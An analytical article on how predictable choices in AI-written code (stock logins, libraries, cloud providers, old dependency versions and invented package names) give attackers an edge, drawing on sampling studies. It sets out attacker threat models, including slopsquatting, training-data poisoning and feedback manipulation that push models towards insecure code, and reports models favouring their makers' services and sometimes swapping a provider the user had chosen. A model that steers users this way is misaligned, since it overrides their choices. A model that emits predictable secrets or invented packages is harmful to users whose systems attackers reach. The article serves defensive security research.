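# Predictable model defaults as an attack surface

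## What a model default is and how predictability helps an attacker

Large language models now write a great deal of software. People who ask for a program rarely specify everything it needs, so the model chooses the rest. These choices are often similar across users, because many people use the same model and different models learn from much the same public material. Anyone who knows the usual choices can therefore infer something about software they have never seen. Security researchers have begun to measure how predictable these choices are and how much that helps an attacker.

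A working answer to the request "set up a database for my app" needs an account name and password, a version of the database software, a port (the numbered channel on which the server listens), a rule about which machines may connect, and permissions for the account. The user has specified none of these. With a chat assistant, the user at least sees the answer before running it. A coding agent, meaning a model that writes files, runs commands and installs software to finish a task, may leave the user with a working database and no idea what is in the configuration file. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of 142 studies, treat the step from proposing actions to executing them as a security threshold, because a flaw can then reach the developer's machine or a build server directly.

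Researchers at the security firm Check Point gave nearly this request to two mainstream models while investigating a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that breaks into databases by guessing logins. Both models returned nearly identical snippets with stock user names, according to Check Point Research's *Inside GoBruteforcer* (2026). This is only anecdotal evidence, from two models and one request, but it illustrates the phenomenon clearly.

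An *unspecified detail* is one that the program needs but the request leaves open. The *model default* for that detail is the value the model is most likely to produce given the prompt, which is the x with the largest P(x | prompt). The default depends on the prompt as well as the model, so naming a different framework can change it. Every unspecified detail has a default in this sense, even when the model spreads probability thinly over millions of values. Security depends on how probable the default is. A default is *predictable* when an outsider can guess it with better than chance success by querying the same or a similar model.

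### Why different users get similar answers

Model defaults come largely from training data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI trained on Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. They observed that such a model generates code as similar as possible to its training distribution. Fewer than 0.1% of generations matched training code, and those matches were common expressions that recur throughout the language, but the model does reproduce how frequently different choices appear. When the prompt asked for a machine learning package without saying which, 6 of 100 completions suggested TensorFlow and 3 suggested PyTorch, a library that does roughly the same job. Those counts are too small to establish a ratio, but the team also reported that Codex imports interchangeable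 packages at different rates, following patterns in its training data. Check Point explains the stock user names the same way. Tutorials, vendor documentation and forum answers have repeated those names for years, and the models learned from them.

The way a model generates text adds to the effect. A model writes piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from a probability distribution. Raising a setting called the *temperature* makes it choose unlikely pieces more often. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a mid-sized Codex model was 0.2 when it had one attempt at a problem. With 100 attempts it was 0.8, because only one attempt had to succeed and variety made that more likely. Most users want a single answer that works. If the result holds for current products, whose makers choose their own settings, the temperature that serves users best also makes the answer easier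 to predict.

Post-training then turns the raw text predictor (the "base model") into an assistant. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a snapshot after each training stage, across 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The two finished assistants kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity in meaning. Their wording stayed as varied as before or grew more varied, so two answers can look more different than they are.

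That loss is less serious for code, because much of it can come from wrong answers disappearing. Wrong answers accounted for over 90% of the lost diversity on one set of short programming problems and about 62% on another. But these problems test whether a function returns the right result. A user name or a port number has many acceptable values, and the benchmarks provide little evidence of how a model spreads its choices among them.

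Human taste may be part of the cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people who rate answers tend to favour those the base model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct. It also reports that some combinations of model and dataset instead produce answers that are too varied. Scale alone does not seem to solve the problem. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger base models were no less diverse than smaller ones, but among post-trained models the larger ones were less diverse, and more post-training examples reduced diversity further.

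An attacker may not know which model a victim used, so similarity between models matters too. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) reported that models repeat themselves and resemble one another. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) scored how close answers were in meaning, with higher scores meaning closer. Two answers from the same model averaged 0.857, answers from two different models 0.750, and answers from two people 0.657. By these figures, querying the wrong model is less accurate than querying the right one, but still more accurate than guessing what a person would write.

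Answers to one prompt score as similar partly because they answer the same prompt. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that between 20% and 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas already exceed 0.8, a threshold that Jiang and colleagues used for convergence. The original same-prompt pairs crossed that threshold two to three times as often, so an effect remained after correcting for this baseline. But average similarity is the wrong measure of what an attacker can predict, because two configuration files can be 99% alike and still differ in the password, which is the part the attacker needs.

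### Predictable and insecure are different properties

An *insecure default* is unsafe whether or not anyone can predict it. A default can be insecure or predictable without being both, as these invented examples show.

| | Safe in itself | Insecure in itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | In nearly every answer, the database accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. | In nearly every answer, the database accepts connections from anywhere on the internet. |
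| **Hard to predict** | The setup script draws a fresh password from the operating system's random number generator. | Each answer installs a different old version of a library, and every one of those versions has a published vulnerability. |

An attacker doesn't need to be clever to exploit a model's insecure defaults. When Chen and colleagues asked Codex to create encryption keys, a significant fraction of the results used clearly unsafe parameters, and larger models showed no clear improvement. Jha and colleagues argue that models generally write insecure code because training rewards code that runs and follows the request literally, while security requirements usually go unstated. Attackers can find the resulting vulnerabilities by scanning the internet, without knowing what caused them. If they can predict the model's defaults, they can search faster because they know what to try first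 and where.

A safe, predictable default is mostly harmless and often good. It is reasonable for nearly every generated program to use the same well-maintained library, but if someone finds a flaw in that library, all of those programs have it at once (the *monoculture* problem).

### Secrets, settings and dependencies

Whether predictability does damage depends on what the detail is for.

A secret, such as a password or a signing key, must be unguessable. For secrets, the two columns of the table are equivalent, because any predictable secret is unsafe. A string of twenty mixed characters will satisfy a password-strength meter but still be useless as a password if the model writes the same string for other people.

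Settings such as ports, permissions, connection rules and encryption modes must be safe even when the attacker knows them. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the system and that only the key is secret. Varying an unsafe setting from one user to the next only delays an attacker, who can still find it by checking.

A dependency is outside software that a program installs and relies on. Its name must lead to the genuine package, in a version without known vulnerabilities. The name does not need to be secret, and picking packages at random would send users to obscure, badly maintained ones. Predicting the name still helps an attacker in one case, when the model suggests a package that does not exist and the attacker registers it first (*slopsquatting*).

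The database request contains all of these. The password is a secret, the port and the permissions are settings, and the database software is a dependency. The account name is harder to classify. Nobody designs it to be secret, but a stock name still helps an attacker because, as Check Point points out, a botnet guessing passwords also needs a valid user name that accepts remote logins.

### Measuring how guessable a choice is

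The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. If value *i* has probability p*ᵢ*, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p*ᵢ* log₂ p*ᵢ*

A uniform choice among 2ⁿ options has n bits of entropy, so each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely options. Entropy is an average over the whole distribution, but attackers try the most likely value first and may not need to try the rest. Their first guess succeeds with that value's probability, p_max, which security engineers also express in bits as the *min-entropy*, −log₂ p_max.

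Shannon entropy and min-entropy can differ greatly. Suppose that when a setup script needs a password, a model writes one particular string a third of the time and otherwise draws evenly from 2⁶⁰ other strings. The uncertainty about which of these happens contributes 0.92 bits of Shannon entropy, and the even draw contributes 60 bits two-thirds of the time, or 40 bits on average, for a total of about 40.9 bits. A uniformly chosen password with that much entropy would take around a trillion guesses to crack on average. But an attacker who knows the model's most common string will guess right on the first try a third of the time, so the min-entropy is only 1.6 bits.

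Real output can have this lopsided shape, at least outside software. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the rest were spread across rarer images. The team converted the entropy of those responses into an "effective number" of equally common answers and got 1.86. That figure implies that a guess would be right a little over half the time, but guessing "river" would be right 85% of the time. A study that reports only the entropy of a model's passwords can therefore make them look much safer than they are, so it should also report the share of the most common password.

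### How an attacker uses a default

*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the threat model, for the case of hidden code flaws. In the offline stage, the attacker gives ordinary programming tasks to the same publicly available model family that the victim used, and has all the resulting code to analyse at leisure. In the online stage, the attacker sees only what any visitor to the victim's application sees, and applies what they learned offline. The attacker never breaks into the model provider, reads the victim's prompts or needs the victim's source code.

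The same outline fits the other kinds of default with small changes. For a secret, the online stage is a login attempt. For an invented package name, the attacker may register the name and wait, without ever approaching a victim.

This is worth an attacker's trouble because the offline work is done only once, and each further target takes almost no extra effort. If the invented model above had generated the passwords for 30,000 reachable servers, one attempt at each would open about 10,000 of them without triggering a lockout that requires several failures. A one-in-three chance is therefore excellent for an attacker with many targets, though poor for one with a single guess against a chosen victim.

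The attack depends on three conditions that may fail. The attacker has to know or infer the model family, which Kordonsky and colleagues think is often possible, citing earlier work on identifying models from their output. The victim's prompt has to be similar enough to the attacker's to produce the same default. And the default has to remain after any edits the victim makes before the software goes live.

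Some attackers try to change a model's default instead of only predicting it. Jha and colleagues review attacks that plant crafted code in public training data so that the trained model suggests insecure options. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that even a user with no special access could shift a feedback-trained model, including towards insecure code, using only prompts and up or down votes. Its main experiments used a small 7-billion-parameter model and simulated feedback, so it is uncertain how well the attack works on a large commercial service. Both kinds of attack require the attacker to influence training and then wait for an updated model. An attacker who predicts an existing default doesn't need to do either, and because that default arose without tampering, screening out malicious data would not remove it.

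The precedent is Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016. Manufacturers had shipped cameras, home routers and similar devices with the same factory login on every unit, and many owners never changed it. Mirai tried around sixty of these logins on devices across the internet. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reported that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, and *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) put its peak at 600,000. The hosting company OVH measured attack traffic from the botnet at more than one terabit per second, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. The technique still works, and in July 2026 SC Media's *New Tengu botnet uses hardware watchdog for advanced persistence* described a Mirai descendant that spreads by guessing logins.

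A factory password is more predictable than a model default because it is identical on every unit and is often printed in the manual. A model default comes up only some of the time, varies with the prompt and can change when the provider releases a new version, so a list of model defaults would be less reliable than a list of factory passwords and would become outdated. But an attacker may benefit from model defaults without studying a model. Check Point does not think the botnet it investigated specifically targets AI-assisted installations. The botnet's operators were trying user names that had circulated in tutorials for years, and the models had learned those names from the same tutorials.

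## Sampling experiments: which libraries and versions models choose

The simplest way to find a model default is to ask for the same thing many times and count how often each answer appears. Researchers write prompts that leave a choice open, send them to several models, and extract the library, cloud service or version that each answer uses. If one value appears n times in k answers, n/k estimates its probability. The largest such share estimates the chance that an attacker's first guess is right.

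With only three answers to a prompt, researchers can't distinguish a choice that a model makes 70% of the time from one it makes 95% of the time, but with a hundred they can. A choice's share of one model's answers to one prompt shows how well an attacker who knows both the model and the prompt could predict that choice, while a share pooled over many models and tasks shows how well an attacker could guess without knowing either. A high pooled share is therefore more worrying.

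### Libraries

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models that were current in 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2. They began with 525 Python tasks whose descriptions named none of the libraries in the reference solution. They posed each task three times, with an instruction to use an external library. For every model, the three most common libraries were NumPy (numerical arrays), pandas (tables) and Matplotlib (charts). NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it.

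Each model used 32 to 39 distinct libraries across the whole set, and the reference solutions used 34. The team interprets the models' low counts as a lack of diversity, but the tasks may largely explain them.

The open-ended half of the experiment is better evidence. The team described five projects in general terms and collected 100 answers per model for each. For the database project, every model used the library SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its answers. For the web scraper, all eight models used the same two libraries every time. Answers for web servers varied more, with Flask in 88% overall and the newer FastAPI in 9%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask. The open models gave more repetitive answers than the closed ones, which fits their lower default temperatures (0.6 to 0.7, against 1.0), since lower temperatures reduce variety.

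Programming languages followed the same pattern. The team described five more projects for which Python is a poor choice because speed or control over memory matters. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for such work. When the team asked the models to rank languages for these projects, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. An outsider who wants to learn a model's default therefore has to collect code it writes, because its recommendations are a poor predictor.

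Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) by five coding agents and found 3,988 different external libraries. They contrast this variety with the narrow preferences in earlier experiments. But the pull requests came from 1,832 existing repositories in four programming languages, and an agent that edits a project mostly works with the libraries already there. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new dependency. Variety across projects written by different people is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would choose libraries for a new one.

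Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, came closer to that case. They gave the coding agent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests inside real repositories, without naming any tool. According to Amplifying's *Tech Directory*, which breaks down the results, Claude Code chose GitHub's automation service in 152 of 162 cases for automated building and testing, and Stripe in 64 of 70 for payments. But the most common choice overall was for the agent to write its own code, which it did in 12 of the 20 categories. That tendency seems to be growing. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 built their own solution in about 21% of responses, against 11% to 14% for three older models. Amplifying sells such measurements to tool makers, so it benefits if the choices seem important. Custom code leaves an attacker no package to compromise,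 though it can have recurring flaws of its own.

### Cloud services

Many programs also need an outside service to store files, send email or turn speech into text. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied which services models choose, using 17,014 prompts covering 30 kinds of application and seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each prompt that contained no existing code, they sampled 20 answers.

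The Gini index of provider concentration is 0 when every provider gets an equal share and approaches 1 when a single provider gets everything. Its median across models and applications was 0.80. This is not a direct measure of an attacker's chance of success, because the index depends on how many providers appear. If one of five providers is chosen every time, the index is (5 − 1)/5, or 0.80, but with twenty providers it would be 0.95. The raw shares are more useful. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs, and the figure was over 78.7% across all seven models. In other categories, the shares differed widely between models. For marketing email, 80.4% of GPT-4o's answers used the standard mail protocol SMTP, compared with 19.7% for Llama 3.1.

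Sampling models can reveal preferences that market share would not predict. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. In the generated code for cloud hosting, Amazon's share exceeded 30%, but Microsoft's was 2%.

Models also sometimes overrode a choice the user had already made. When the prompt included code built on one provider's service, the model switched to another provider in 11,582 of 571,057 cases, or 2%. Most of these switches happened when the model was debugging code or translating it into another programming language.

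An obvious suspicion is that models steer users towards the products of the company that made them. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested it in May 2026 with ten models whose makers own, or have close ties to, a cloud business and three controls without such ties. The 20 scenarios each offered comparable services from several providers. The team measured bias as the difference

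bias = (share of the model's choices that go to its own provider) − (share of the controls' choices that go to that provider)

Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant positive bias when they wrote code in a single answer. The largest bias was 18.8 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It rose to 39.2 points when the model worked as an agent and built a ten-file repository. All seven affiliated models tested as agents had a positive bias.

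The agents' choices within a program were also correlated. Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file in 75.6% of runs, and in those runs Google accounted for 90.3% of the choices in later files that did unrelated jobs. Anyone who can observe one service in such a program can make a good guess at the others. The bias figure alone does not measure predictability, because if a model and the controls all chose Amazon every time, the bias would be zero but the choice would be perfectly predictable. Catal and colleagues tested no Anthropic models, and they caution that their results are not evidence of intent.

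### Versions

An old version of a dependency may contain flaws that later versions fix. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how models choose versions. Its benchmark, PinTrace, consists of 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow involving 267 libraries, balanced so that a few popular libraries would not dominate the sample. Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question.

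Each model answered once in each of two modes. In *inline* mode, the prompt told the model to write a version number in a comment beside every library it imported. In *explicit* mode, the prompt asked for the code and a separate requirements file, which lists the project's dependencies for Python's installer. The team checked each version against PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and then against a database of CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

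| Range across the ten models | Inline mode | Explicit mode |
|---|---|---|
| Library references with a version | 26.83%–95.18% | 6.45%–59.19% |
| Valid versions with a known CVE | 32.85%–45.78% | 16.30%–32.37% |
| Tasks with at least one such version | 36.70%–55.70% | 21.80%–44.30% |

The paper emphasises that 36.70% to 55.70% of tasks were exposed in inline mode. Its summary describes this as a share of the tasks in which the model specified versions, but the formula divides by all 1,000 tasks. Between 62.75% and 74.51% of the vulnerable versions were rated High or Critical.

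Two parts of the method push these rates up. PinTrace includes only libraries with at least one recorded CVE, so ordinary code that uses other libraries would be less exposed. And when a model gave no version, the team substituted the newest release as of February 2026, which could also have a known CVE. In explicit mode, for example, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6.45% of its library references, yet 28.1% of its tasks counted as exposed. In inline mode, it gave a version for 95.18% of its references, and 46.2% of its tasks counted as exposed. The difference of about 18 points is a fairer rough estimate of the exposure added by the model's own version choices than the full 46.2%.

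The harm does seem real. All ten models had more exposed tasks in the mode where they specified more versions. That includes Qwen3-30B, the only model that specified more versions in the requirements file than in comments.

#### Old releases, and the same ones

The models mostly chose releases from well before their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. The median release chosen by Kimi-K2.5 dated from July 2023, nine months before its cutoff. For Qwen3.5-397B the median gap was 31 months, and the other eight models fell between these two. Wang and colleagues attribute the lag to older releases appearing more often in training data, since a release that has been out for years is in far more tutorials and project files than one from last month.

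Training on newer data did not necessarily lead models to choose newer releases. Qwen3.5-397B had the latest cutoff of the ten models, January 2026, but the median release it chose dated from June 2023, a month earlier than Kimi-K2.5's. The lags are less certain than the release dates because the makers of six of the models publish no cutoff. The team asked those models for their cutoffs, and both ends of the 9-to-31-month range depend on their answers. GPT-5.4, which has a published cutoff, lagged by about 16 months.

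Depending on the model, 72.27% to 91.37% of the CVEs in its chosen versions were public before its training cutoff, so a lack of available information doesn't fully explain the choices. Even if the training data contains both a security notice and a version number, the model may not connect them when it writes an import line. In the team's tests, telling models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped, but supplying a safe version number did help.

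For an attacker, the agreement between models matters more than the age of the releases. Version 2.31.0 appeared in 75% of the version comments for Requests, a library for fetching data from the web, although PyPI offers over fifty releases. The min-entropy is therefore −log₂ 0.75, or about 0.4 bits, compared with 5.6 bits for an even choice among fifty. For NumPy, 43% of the version comments gave the same release. These shares pool all ten models and a wide range of tasks, so an attacker can use them to guess a version without knowing the victim's model or request.

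Five releases with known CVEs, including Requests 2.31.0, each appeared in the output of at least nine models. The paper ranks Django 6.0.1 first among them, with 400 occurrences across all ten models. This count is probably an artefact of filling in missing versions, because Django 6.0.1 came out in January 2026 and the paper also reports that GPT-5.4 never specified a release later than its August 2025 cutoff.

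The claim that models converge on a small set of risky releases also needs some qualification. The ten most frequent vulnerable releases made up 26% of the 6,378 vulnerable choices, and the rest were spread over more than 1,200 others. Some of that spread arises because the team balanced the questions across libraries. The results don't support the idea that a few releases account for most of the exposure, though they do support strong agreement on the version once the library is given, at least for popular libraries.

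### Agents that can look up the answer

PinTrace asked models to recall a version from memory. An agent can instead run the package installer, which looks up the newest release by itself. Wang and colleagues make no claims about agents.

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, measured which dependency versions agents choose when a prompt asks for a feature without mentioning any dependency. They wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six package ecosystems, and ran each three times with two agents, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode. They called a dependency *stale* if its declaration did not fetch the latest release.

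Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 42 of 180 runs (23%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 180 (30%). The paper reports higher rates, 29% of 146 runs and 39% of 139, because it excludes one run that timed out and the runs in which the agent never declared the dependency that the task was designed to elicit.

These averages combine ecosystems with nearly opposite results. In GitHub Actions, where a project lists ready-made steps for automated building and testing, both agents were stale in all 30 runs. With PyPI and with npm, the main registry for JavaScript, neither agent was stale in any valid run. GitHub Actions has no installer command, so the agents typed a version from memory, writing version 4 of one common step when version 7 was current. For Python and JavaScript, they usually ran a command that fetched the latest release. Results for Java's Maven system fell in between. Opus queried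 the registry before writing the file in 24 of 30 runs and was stale in 6, while DeepSeek queried it in 14 and was stale in 19.

PinTrace's Python results probably exaggerate the problem for current agents starting a Python project, but agents still rely on memory when they have no convenient way to check versions. Using an outdated version is also much less serious than using a vulnerable one. The latest release may contain no security fixes, and the agents sometimes chose an older one deliberately, for instance because the newest would not run on the installed version of the language.

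Evidence from finished work points the same way, but with a rate of known vulnerabilities near 2% rather than near 50%. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared dependency changes by agents and by people in public projects. Agents selected a version with a vulnerability already known at the time in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.6% for people. The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to fix, because 36.8% of them required a move to a new major version, which can break existing code, compared with 12.9% for people. The agents and the people were not doing identical tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

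### From a known flaw to a usable one

Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a programming task that needs *cryptography*, a widely used Python library for encryption. The model writes plausible code and marks the import with version 41.0.3, which has seven known CVEs. That version exists and installs without an error, so nothing alerts the developer.

An attacker can exploit one of the seven CVEs only if the program calls the faulty routine and the attacker can supply the input that triggers the flaw. For example, if the flaw is in a routine that reads a particular certificate format, a program that only encrypts text never calls it. The paper counts CVEs without tracing which of them the code can reach, and it describes its exposure rates as an upper bound on what attackers could exploit.

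The vulnerable version also has to remain in place until the software is deployed. Often it would not, because the versions the models chose could not be installed together or did not match the code. Between 36.70% and 55.70% of inline tasks contained a known CVE, but with Python 3.12 only 7.6% to 26.3% both contained one and passed the team's compatibility check, which tests installation and then looks for mismatches between the code and the library. In the remaining cases with a CVE, the developer would have hit an error and had to change something, possibly the version. The check is imperfect, since some code that fails it still runs, and more of the old releases install on older versions of Python.

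Models do not always give users a version. Twist and Zhang cite earlier work in which models mentioned version constraints in only about 9% of conversations about libraries, whereas PinTrace's inline prompt always required a version. When no version is specified, the installer normally fetches the latest compatible release, so the model's preference for an old release has no effect.

If a vulnerable version reaches a live system, upgrading within the same major version may not remove every CVE. For 95% of the vulnerable releases in PinTrace, every release in the same major series had at least one, so a developer who wanted none would have to move to a different major version or another library. Having no CVEs is a strict standard, though, and a later release in the same series may fix the serious flaw and retain only a minor one.

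Predicting a software version helps an attacker most when the version is hard to see from outside. A web server often reveals its software, so scanning works just as well as guessing. Libraries inside a program are usually harder to detect, so knowing that three-quarters of generated version comments name the same release narrows the list of published flaws worth considering. None of these experiments tested whether that advantage leads to more successful attacks.

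### The value of a popular target

Choosing the popular library is often safer for an individual user. Twist and colleagues point out that well-established, actively maintained libraries tend to produce more reliable code, and many people are likely to notice problems in them.

Model defaults become a problem when many users make the same choice. An attacker who takes over a library once reaches every project that installs the malicious release. If models raise a library's share of new projects from 40% to 80%, the same attack reaches twice as many of them. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about services, where a preference for a few providers could spread the flaws in those providers' products. Model defaults make popular libraries bigger targets, but attackers hardly need to sample models to find those libraries, since registries publish download counts.

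The compromise of litellm in March 2026 shows how much attackers can gain from a popular target. The library gives programs a common way to call models from many companies, and according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, users downloaded it about 3.4 million times in one day. Attackers published two malicious releases on PyPI on 24 March. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the code stole credentials and spread to Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the releases were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, and that the intrusion probably began with Trivy, a security scanner in the project's build process. The attack was discovered quickly partly by luck, because a bug in the malware made it launch copies of itself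 until the host machine failed.

No published account seems to link the compromise to the libraries that models choose. It was discovered after the AI programming editor Cursor started a helper program on the victim's machine, and the helper's installer automatically downloaded the newest litellm because no version was pinned. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* says "no LLM trickery" was involved. The incident shows the value of a widely used package to attackers, but it is not evidence that they have exploited a model default.

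The incident also shows that an older version can be safer than the latest one. The malicious releases were the newest ones, and LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reports no sign of compromise in the 20 versions the company checked. Users of the official Docker image, a ready-made installation with fixed versions, were not affected. During those 40 minutes, an agent that always fetched the latest release could have installed malware, while one that recalled an older version from its training data would have avoided it.

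## Sampling experiments: package names that do not exist

When a model names a library from memory, it sometimes gives the name of a package that doesn't exist, which researchers call *package hallucination*. Usually the installer can't find the package and stops with an error. But PyPI and npm let anyone publish under most unused names, so an attacker who knows which names models invent can register one and publish malware under it.

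### How a model comes to invent a name

A model writes a package name piece by piece, like any other text, and cannot check a registry without a tool. It usually gets familiar names right, but for a less familiar task it may produce a plausible name for a package that does not exist.

Sometimes a model merges two real names. 張's *幽靈依賴* (2026) explains that models combined react-codemod and jscodeshift, two JavaScript tools for rewriting code automatically, into react-codeshift. The security company Aikido found that name in instructions that a model had apparently written for coding agents, and one of its researchers has since claimed it.

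A model can also confuse a module with the package that contains it. Python programmers install an image library under the name Pillow but load it with `import PIL`, because Python doesn't require the two names to match. A model that has seen the import line thousands of times may tell the user to install PIL. The wrong name may also belong to an unrelated package. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The PDF tool is called tabula-py, while the PyPI package named tabula formats text tables and was last updated in 2012.

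Naming conventions also mislead models. On npm, an organisation can group its packages under a shared prefix called a scope. Programs built with the Ember web framework import modules with names like @ember/service, which look like separate packages under an @ember scope, so a model may tell the user to install one. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, points out that Ember ships those modules only inside its main package.

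Published counts don't show how common each of these errors is, but they rule out some simpler explanations for most of the invented names. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) compared 76,489 invented Python names with the names of real packages. Only 13.4% were within two character changes of a real name, so most were not misspellings. Only 133 had belonged to packages since deleted from PyPI. A larger group, 8.7%, were names of real JavaScript packages that the model had offered to a Python user.

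When the team restricted four models to their more likely tokens, the rate of invented names rose slightly, which suggests that an invented name is often the model's most probable answer rather than the result of unlucky sampling. But when asked directly, three of the four models could tell the names they had invented from real packages with more than 75% accuracy. As with the vulnerable versions in PinTrace, a model may have relevant information that it does not use while writing code.

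### Slopsquatting and the importance of repetition

The security researcher Bar Lanyado described the attack in 2023. In the Trend Micro report *Slopsquatting*, Park credits the attack's name to Seth Larson, who works on the security of Python's package system. "Slopsquatting" is a play on "typosquatting", the older trick of registering a misspelling of a popular package's name and waiting for someone to type it by mistake.

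In Spracklen and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can query the same models as the victims but can't alter them. The attacker collects package names that the models suggest but the registry lacks, and publishes a malicious package under one of them. Later, a user asks a similar question, receives the same name and installs the package without investigating it. Installation alone can run the attacker's code. Churilov adopts this threat model and adds that neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. The main expense is querying the models, and Churilov's pipeline recorded a cost of about $1,160 for its survey.

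An attacker needs a particular invented package name to have a high probability, summed over the prompts that people actually send, so a high error rate alone is not enough. Suppose two models each invent a package name in 5% of their answers to a common question. If one always invents the same name, registering it covers all of that model's errors, whereas if the other invents a different name every time, an attacker who registers one of those names will probably never see it again.

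Sampling helps the attacker because a single query is much more likely to reveal a name that the model writes nine times in ten than one it writes once in a hundred. The names an attacker collects therefore tend to recur more often than invented names in general.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Of the 2.23 million package names the models produced, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. All three commercial models came from OpenAI, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate of the three, at 3.59%.

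To measure repetition, the team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and sent each one ten more times. The original name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts, one to nine times for 18%, and never for 39%. An attacker who knows a prompt in the 43% group can predict the name almost perfectly.

That 43% may overstate how much repetition ordinary users would see. The main experiment used a temperature of 0.7 for writing code but 0.01, which removes nearly all randomness, for questions that asked for a list of packages. If the repetition test used the same settings, the low temperature accounts for some of the repetition.

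The team also found that models naming a wider range of packages invented more package names. The narrow preferences described in the previous section, such as using NumPy in answers that did not need it, may therefore reduce these errors, because a model that uses only a few well-known libraries has fewer chances to get a name wrong.

The error rates depend heavily on how the team collected the names. Explicit install commands appeared in only 7% of the output, so the team also asked each model which packages its code required and which would help with the original question. The instructions for the second query required the reply to begin with a package name, even though some Stack Overflow questions need no package, which could have led models to invent one.

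A simple check against PyPI also counts Python's standard library modules as invented packages, because they come with the language and are not listed there. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that this mistake can inflate Python hallucination rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. They measured it on small open models, so some of the 21.7% rate for open models in 2024 may be an artefact.

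The choice of prompts can change the measured rate even more than these counting errors. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in three languages and found invented names in 0.22% to 46.15% of prompts, depending on the model and language. Larger models and those with better scores on coding benchmarks generally invented fewer. One of the request templates asked for five libraries that perform a given task, which encourages models to invent names when fewer than five exist. It is therefore hard to interpret a single rate of package invention without knowing the prompts used to measure it.

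### Five models in 2026

Churilov reran Spracklen and colleagues' prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures. The table shows the share of package mentions that named an invented package and, in the last column, the share of answers with at least one such mention.

| Model | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | All mentions | Answers affected |
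|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by one measure and best by the other. It refused or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package.

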